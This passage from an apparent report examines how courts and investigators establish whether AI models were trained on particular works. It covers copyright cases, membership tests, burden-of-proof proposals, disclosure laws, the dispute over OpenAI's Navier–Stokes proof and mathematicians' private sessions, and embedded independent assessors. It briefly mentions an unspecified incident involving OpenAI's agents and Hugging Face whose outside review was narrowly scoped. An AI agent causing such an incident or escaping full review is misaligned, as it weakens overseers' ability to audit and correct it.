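| Bartz v. Anthropic, California | Download records and admissions | Training was fair use, keeping pirated books was not; $1.5 billion settlement |
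| GEMA v. OpenAI, Munich | Song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced | Mostly won by GEMA |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI, London | Stability's admission that it had used some Getty images | Mostly won by Stability |

Ross, a start-up, trained its legal search tool on questions that lawyers at another company had written using Westlaw headnotes, which are Thomson Reuters's short summaries of points in court decisions. The case therefore concerns derived data. The judge compared 2,830 questions with the matching headnotes and decisions, and found strong circumstantial evidence that 2,243 headnotes had been copied, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. The decisions served as a control. If a question resembled the headnote more than the decision both were based on, the shared source could not easily explain the resemblance. The judge also relied on a concession by Ross's expert. An appeal was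 heard in June 2026, according to Contreras (2026), a law professor's summary of AI copyright cases.

In Bartz, authors sued Anthropic over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic's records showed what it had downloaded, so nobody had to infer this from how its Claude models behaved. Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. He also refused to rule for Anthropic on some other copies because it had "dodged discovery" about them, according to the law firm White & Case's *Two California District Judges Rule That Using Books to Train AI*. The $1.5 billion settlement covered books in the downloaded collections, whether or not they had affected a model.

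GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. It had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics with simple prompts, and the chatbot reproduced much of them. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and that users are responsible for what they make the chatbot write. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court rejected both arguments. It held that memorised lyrics in the weights count as copies, and that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. Extraction tests rely on the same reasoning about coincidence, although the court did not need to calculate a probability.

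Getty, a picture agency, also had good evidence of use, because Stability accepted that its training data included some of Getty's pictures. Early versions of Stability's image generator also produced distorted Getty watermarks, which acted as accidental canaries. But Getty dropped its training claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and UK copyright law does not cover copying in other countries. The High Court held that the model was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store the pictures. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim about the watermarks.

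The Munich and London courts reached different conclusions about whether a model can contain a copy, partly because the facts before them differed. The Munich court saw long passages of protected text, while nobody in London had shown that the image generator stored the disputed photographs. Records of where the model was trained would have helped Getty more than a better membership test.

### Experts and error rates

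US federal courts admit expert evidence only if the side offering it shows that it probably rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in Daubert v. Merrell Dow, judges may consider whether a method can be tested, whether other experts have reviewed it and generally accept it, and what its error rate is. German judges have no such test for admitting evidence and weigh all the evidence before them. English courts decide whether expert evidence is needed and can limit it.

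The error rate is the main difficulty for membership inference. A positive result from a test with 20% power and a 1% false positive rate could meet the 50% standard if other evidence put the probability of use above about 5%. With a 10% false positive rate, the other evidence would have to put it above 33%. A claimant who can't measure the false positive rate can't tell the judge which of these figures applies. Canaries avoid this problem, and a long reproduced passage avoids most of it, since a judge can compare the passage with the original.

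Ertan and colleagues further object that a developer could defeat the tests by paraphrasing texts before training. To test this, they had language models write three paraphrases of each prose section and kept the one that best preserved the meaning while sharing the fewest words with the original. They then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on these paraphrases and ran nine membership tests. The tests detected some use of the original texts but were much less accurate when the model had trained on paraphrases, even though it had learned the same content.

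The argument assumes that the judge cannot see the training data, which was not true in the Times case. A developer who paraphrases a book has to copy it first, and the paraphrasing program may leave records that a court can demand. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on a membership test alone, but weaker evidence against using a lawsuit to find out what happened.

Courts have accepted simpler technical evidence. In Kadrey v. Meta, another 2025 case about books, the judge relied on expert evidence that Meta's Llama models would reproduce no more than about 50 words of any of the plaintiffs' books. Meta did not deny training on the books, so this evidence addressed what the models could output. Results for one book are also weak evidence about another. Cooper and colleagues recovered a Harry Potter novel from a Llama model, but that novel was not part of the case.

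Other disputes concern the experts. *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the defendants in the Databricks case want to exclude a witness who asked ChatGPT whether a model had memorised certain works. In another Mealey's report (2026), authors reply that using a language model for testing is no reason to exclude an expert. The reliability of such testing depends on what the language model did. ChatGPT has no special knowledge of another model's training data, so its opinion about that data is nearly worthless. But if it only judged whether two passages were similar, people could check a sample of its judgements and calculate an error rate. Chat GPT Is Eating the World reports that Breyer has set a hearing on the experts for December 18, 2026.

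Judges also look at how experts and lawyers prepare their evidence. Law360 reports that in 2025 a judge struck out part of a statement by Anthropic's expert because it cited a study that did not exist. In the OpenAI litigation, the claimants withdrew a study in October 2026 after OpenAI pointed out that the claimants' lawyers had not disclosed paying for it.

### Presuming use unless the developer disproves it

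In December 2025, French senators led by Laure Darcos introduced a bill that would shift the burden of proof to AI companies. Courts would presume that a company had used a protected work if some indication from the AI system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. The company could then try to prove that it had not used the work.

The European Parliament has considered a similar rule for the whole EU. In a 2025 draft report, Axel Voss, a German member, proposed presuming that a developer had used a copyrighted work if the developer had not met its transparency duties. The Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI in March 2026. The resolution does not change the law, because only the European Commission can formally propose EU legislation.

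Supporters argue that the developer should carry the burden of proof because it has the evidence. The Times case shows that obtaining this evidence is expensive even for a large company, and a single novelist could hardly afford to try. A presumption would also reward developers who keep good records. Under the current rules, a developer without records may be harder to sue than one who has them. The EU's 2024 directive on defective products already takes this approach, letting courts presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.

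Opponents can reply that it is hard for developers to prove they did not use a work. A developer may have trained on trillions of words from millions of websites, and a near-copy of the disputed text could be anywhere among them. If a vague resemblance in style were enough to trigger the presumption of use, developers who had never used a work might have to pay for a licence or settle. Large companies could more easily afford the records and lawyers needed for a defence than small ones could. Developers would also have to reveal trade secrets, unless the court kept the evidence confidential.

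The fairness of such a presumption depends mainly on what triggers it and what evidence can rebut it. A long reproduced passage would be a reasonable trigger, but a positive result from a membership test with an unknown false positive rate would not. A negative test result should not be enough to rebut the presumption. A complete training record, checked for near-copies and derived texts, would be much better evidence, so the rule would in practice require developers to keep such records.

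A presumption of use would also not settle whether that use was legal. EU law allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, unless the owner has reserved that right. A developer that failed to rebut the presumption could still argue that this exception protected it.

### What disclosure laws reveal

Two laws already require developers to publish some information about their training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they trained on. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027. The Commission's template asks for:

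- the approximate amount of each type of data, which for text means choosing between less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion
- the names of large public datasets
- the names of the web crawlers used and when they collected data
- the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content collected, with a shorter list for small companies
- whether the provider used licensed data, data from its users, or text written by AI models

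California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must include the datasets' sources or owners, the kinds of data and a rough number of items. Developers must also state whether the data includes copyrighted works or personal information, whether they bought or licensed it, when they collected it, how they cleaned it, and whether they used synthetic data.

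These summaries are useful for deciding where to look. If a developer lists a pirate library among its datasets, an author whose book is in that library has a good basis for a lawsuit. A summary that conflicts with a developer's internal files could also damage the developer's credibility in court.

Disclosure rules cover datasets and websites rather than individual works. A blog outside the top 10% of domains would not appear on the EU list, even if the developer had copied every post. If a newspaper's domain does appear, the developer may still have filtered out the article in dispute. The AI Act's introductory text says that the EU's AI Office should check whether providers have met their duties without assessing the training data work by work.

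The planner would learn even less. The developer could truthfully report that it had trained on user conversations and on text written by its own models, whether or not the planner's chats were among those conversations.

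## A dispute over mathematicians' private AI sessions

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had solved a famous problem closely related to one that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had worked on. The two mathematicians had been putting unpublished drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. The company denied looking at their work, but it gave two different answers about whether their sessions could have helped train the model.

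### Two proofs in three weeks

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements, labelled A to D. Proving A or B would show that the flow stays smooth, while proving C or D would show that it can break down. C and D allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid. The Euler equations are a simpler version without viscosity, the internal friction that slows a fluid.

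Buckmaster and Alpöge were trying to produce blowups with a smooth outside force by extending a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had used with rougher forces. Buckmaster and Alpöge used Codex and Anthropic's Claude, and made slow progress for most of a year. On August 15 they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations, and a week later they had verified it with Lean, a program that checks proofs. They did not yet have a blowup for Navier–Stokes.

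OpenAI writes that it had been training a new internal model since August 28. On September 1, its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems, and they had the model work on all the open ones. Nearly 100 copies of the model, working as agents, found an Euler blowup with no outside force in about 50 hours. OpenAI gave this result to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and moved more agents to that problem. On September 5, about 88 hours after the start, a group of around 10,000 agents found a Navier–Stokes blowup with a smooth outside force, which settles C and D.

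The next day, Buckmaster spoke with Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, and one of Bubeck's colleagues. Buckmaster asked whether the model had been trained on the pair's Codex sessions or had access to them. He says they told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* (2026). He also alleges that Bubeck wanted to keep Alpöge off a joint paper. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* (2026) reports that Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

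The pair released their Euler result on September 7, and OpenAI released its proof on September 8. Buckmaster wrote, "I do not know whether our data was used," and said he was "not accusing anyone of anything".

### What OpenAI has ruled out

| Date | OpenAI's answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| September 6, as Buckmaster recalls it | The model did not look up user data | Training |
| September 8 | Its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work before publication, and nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It is unlikely, but OpenAI "cannot rule out", that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models | Whether such data did help |
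| September 9 | It is "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months to have influenced the system "in any way, including training" | Earlier prompts, Alpöge's prompts and other OpenAI products |

The September 9 answer is stronger than the September 8 answer but covers less, so the two are consistent. The later denial covers the two months from early July to September 9, including the weeks around the August 15 breakthrough. If it is true, the model did not learn the Euler proof from Buckmaster's Codex prompts. But it leaves out most of the project, including earlier months when the pair were already working through the method of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and improving preliminary results. A model trained on sessions from those months could have learned that this direction was promising, even though the sessions contained no proof of an Euler blowup.

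OpenAI gave the later answer to the New York Times, and the sentence that Smithsonian Magazine quotes includes no reason. The training dates alone don't explain the answer, since a model in training from August 28 could have used conversations from July. Perhaps OpenAI takes more than two months to turn conversations into training data, or Buckmaster had opted out by early July. OpenAI could easily document either explanation but does not appear to have done so.

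### Which sessions OpenAI could train on

OpenAI lists public web pages, data from partners and information from its users as the three sources for developing its models. Whether it could use a particular session depends on the opt-out setting and the type of account. The default exclusion for business customers also covers the API, which programmers use to connect to OpenAI's models, according to Popular AI's *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (2026). Live Science says it is unclear which kind of account Buckmaster had. If he had a business account with the default settings, OpenAI should not have trained on his sessions.

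De-identification would hardly have protected the mathematics, because a draft proof has few personal details to remove. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* on September 14 that people were reading real ChatGPT conversations to help OpenAI improve its models. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Project Lily* that hundreds of contractors do this work and sometimes read whole conversations. They do not see user names, and OpenAI tries to remove personal details first, though it admits that some get through.

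Neither article suggests that a contractor read the mathematicians' sessions, but OpenAI's September 8 denial would not clearly cover that possibility. A contractor who rated one of the pair's conversations in June as routine work would not be one of the researchers on the project, and would not have opened it to solve Navier–Stokes. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action over these outside reviews, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, but the lawsuit concerns privacy, not the origin of any proof.

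### Rumour, access and training

The pair's work could have influenced OpenAI's proof through a rumour, access to their files during the effort, or training, and showing that any one of these happened requires different evidence.

OpenAI's own account suggests that the rumour influenced its decision to start. "We were curious if ours could do it too," chief executive Sam Altman wrote, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Without the pair's work there would have been no rumour, and OpenAI would probably not have started on September 1. The proof's timing therefore depended on the existence of their work, though not necessarily on its content. No test of the model could detect this kind of dependence.

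It matters a great deal whether the rumour included the method. A research team that hears only that somebody has solved a problem learns that an attempt might succeed, but if it also hears that they used a smooth outside force, it learns where to look. OpenAI says it gave statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, which suggests that its staff did not know which statements to favour. The rumour they describe was also wrong, since the pair had not solved a prize problem. But Buckmaster says OpenAI first told him that the model had simply been given the problem statement, and that a more complicated story emerged during the call.

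OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation into how the work began. An investigator would need the staff's messages about the rumour as well as the prompts, because a hint could have affected which groups of agents the staff encouraged.

Access during the effort is easier to check. The agents could run programs and read a stored copy of the internet, which could have contained Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers but not their private drafts. A complete access log would show whether anyone opened the Codex sessions. The log would also have to cover Codex itself, because OpenAI used it to combine the most useful findings from different groups.

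Even if the prompts and logs were spotless, the model could have learned something from the sessions in training.

### How much the shared method proves

OpenAI's Euler proof is poor evidence of copying because it needs no outside force, unlike the pair's proof, and Bubeck said the model used totally different means. But according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (2026), OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the one the pair had been using. Altman wrote that the approaches "appear to be different", which Buckmaster disputes.

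How strongly the similarity suggests influence depends on how likely the model was to choose that method anyway. Suppose a model that had learned from the sessions would choose it 90% of the time. If a model without them would choose it 45% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 2, and a 50% prior probability of influence rises to 67%. If a model without them would choose it only 5% of the time, the ratio is 18, and the probability rises from 50% to 95%.

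Buckmaster's argument implies a low figure. He wrote that he knew of almost nobody else working on this approach, and that a model would not arrive at it within days from the problem statement alone. Two facts suggest a higher figure. First, the official problem allows an outside force, so any team that tried all four statements would consider it. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (2026), calls this a controversial loophole, and a system searching for any acceptable answer would probably find a loophole. Second, the method was public. Popular AI notes that OpenAI's 166-page paper places its construction in a line of work that includes research by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Two groups that start from the same papers may well produce similar proofs.

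The model's general ability also makes independent discovery more plausible. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's October 6 release, which covered 372 open problems out of about 4,000 that the company had given a model. OpenAI reported full solutions to 63% of them. A system with that record may not need a hint from a user's chat. But these successes don't establish that the model can work without such hints, because other mathematicians may have discussed many of the same problems with ChatGPT. Leech and colleagues also point out that only ten of the results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

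A more informative comparison would look for details that OpenAI's proof shares with the drafts but not with any published paper. The published papers would serve as a control, as the court decisions did in Thomson Reuters v. Ross. Specialists could list the main steps of the Navier–Stokes proof and mark each one as published, present only in the drafts, or new. If the proof used an unusual auxiliary function or choice of constants found only in the drafts, that would be much stronger evidence than the shared use of a smooth force.

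The specialists would have to use drafts that existed by September 5, because later work could not have influenced OpenAI's proof.

If the specialists found no such details, influence would be less likely but still possible, because a model can learn from a conversation that an approach works and then carry it out differently.

### Andreas Thom and the non-sofic group

Andreas Thom, a mathematician at TU Dresden, had raised the same question a month earlier about a result in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which the company announced on August 1. For that result, OpenAI's model Astra constructed the first known non-sofic group. A group is an algebraic structure that describes symmetries. It is sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate every finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes.

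Thom and a colleague had spent months discussing a related problem with ChatGPT, including extensions of his published work with Gábor Kun. He asked OpenAI researchers Bubeck and Mark Sellke whether those conversations were in the training data and whether the model had access to them while it was working. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that Sellke replied in one line that this "did not happen".

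After OpenAI's statement of September 8, Thom published the exchange. "OpenAI is drawing a distinction that its answer to me erased," he wrote in a post quoted in The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* He believes Sellke answered only the question about access, and he calls the reply dishonest. The later statement does not prove the reply was dishonest, because it concerned a different model and different users, and Sellke may have had a good reason to be sure about Thom's chats. But Sellke gave no reason, so Thom could not tell what OpenAI had checked.

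On June 29, about five weeks before the announcement, Thom turned off training on his conversations. OpenAI could still train on his earlier ones. Thom has asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial. The company had not publicly responded by September 10, according to Notebookcheck, and does not appear to have done so since.

Thom was surprised that Astra took the route he had developed with Kun, because most researchers preferred methods based on quantum games. As with Navier–Stokes, though, the basic method was already in print. A selection effect could also explain the match. Suppose one specialist per result had been discussing each of the ten problems with ChatGPT, and the model had a 10% chance of independently choosing that specialist's route. The chance of at least one match would be about 65%, and the person who noticed it would naturally find it suspicious.

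### Evidence that could settle the question

Membership tests would be nearly useless here. Outsiders can't query the internal model, and even OpenAI would struggle to detect a few conversations among trillions of tokens, let alone exercises or summaries made from them. Any test would need the weights the agents used between September 1 and 5, which include at least two sets because OpenAI switched to a further-trained version during the effort. The pair's Euler paper has been public since September 7, so a later version could have learned the same ideas legitimately.

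Extraction is more likely to produce a useful positive result. If a model running those weights completed a distinctive unpublished passage from the drafts, that would be hard to explain unless it had been trained on the sessions or something copied from them. Failure to complete the passage would be only weak evidence that it hadn't been.

The scale of the work limits what attribution scores can show. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and used about 130 billion output tokens, and the final proof drew on all that work. A score for the finished text could miss a session that inspired a decisive message on the second day. The drafts would also get a low score if either they or the published papers would have been enough on their own to produce the result. At best, attribution could identify training items for people to read.

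OpenAI could measure dependence on the sessions directly by returning to a checkpoint from before they entered the training data, retraining without them, and repeating the search. Live Science reports that the company said at a news conference that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. At that price, ten searches with each version of the model would cost $300 million, not including the retraining.

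A smaller experiment could test only the choice of method. OpenAI could ask each model 1,000 times for a plan and count how often it proposed a smooth outside force and the Córdoba–Martínez-Zoroa approach. This would reveal a difference between the models of about four percentage points or more. It would not show whether the sessions had helped with a difficult step later in the proof.

The company's records could settle most of the question at far lower cost. An investigator could go through them in this order:

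1. Check the account type and the full history of the training setting for each mathematician's accounts, as well as any feedback that would have overridden an opt-out. This shows which sessions OpenAI was allowed to use.
2. Check the retention logs to see which sessions still existed when OpenAI assembled each dataset.
3. Use the data manifests, which list the datasets in each stage of training, to find every dataset made from user conversations and the dates it covers.
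4. Trace the sessions into those datasets, including any exercises, ratings or summaries that other programs made from them.
5. Search the datasets for distinctive passages and ideas from the drafts.

If the manifests showed that every user conversation in the training data predated the project, the investigator could stop at step 3, unless a teacher model had been trained on later ones. If the account settings excluded every session from training, the logs would support a denial, but someone would still have to confirm that the software had applied the settings.

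Step 4 may explain why OpenAI could not rule out de-identified data. Once a program removes the account number from a conversation, the company may be unable to trace the conversation to a user. Step 5 would still work, because the mathematicians know what they wrote. They could give the investigator their own sessions and permission to search for them, which would remove much of the privacy objection. The search would find copies easily but might miss some paraphrases.

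All these records come from OpenAI, the party under suspicion, and it would assemble some of them after the complaint. A certificate made during training, as in Training Witnesses, would have fixed the list of training data before anyone knew which sessions would matter. Without one, the investigator would need direct access to OpenAI's systems.

### Assessors inside the laboratories

Some outsiders now have such access for other purposes. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* said that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. The four organisations publish independently,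 but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Assessors with that kind of access could examine a non-reliance claim much better than a mathematician with a ChatGPT account. The dispute concerns OpenAI's model, so METR's arrangement with Anthropic would not help. Assessors at OpenAI could investigate only if their agreement covered user data and training records. They do not need permission to read customers' conversations, or to trace them through the training software, to study how a model behaves.

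An earlier audit shows how much the scope matters. In a September letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) criticised the terms of an outside review of an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Citing the New York Times, the office said OpenAI had dictated those terms to METR and the research group Redwood, giving them data from only one week and limiting other access. One week of records would cover the Navier–Stokes effort from the first prompt to the finished proof. An assessor could learn a lot from them about access to the Codex sessions but almost nothing about training, which could have used conversations from months before.

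Redactions would do less damage if the assessors could still describe their search. They could withhold the names of datasets but publish the dates covered, the number of sessions traced, the kinds of derived data searched, and how often the search found test passages they had planted in a copy of the data. If OpenAI removed those details as confidential and left only the sentence "we found no evidence of use", readers could not tell whether the search was capable of finding such evidence.
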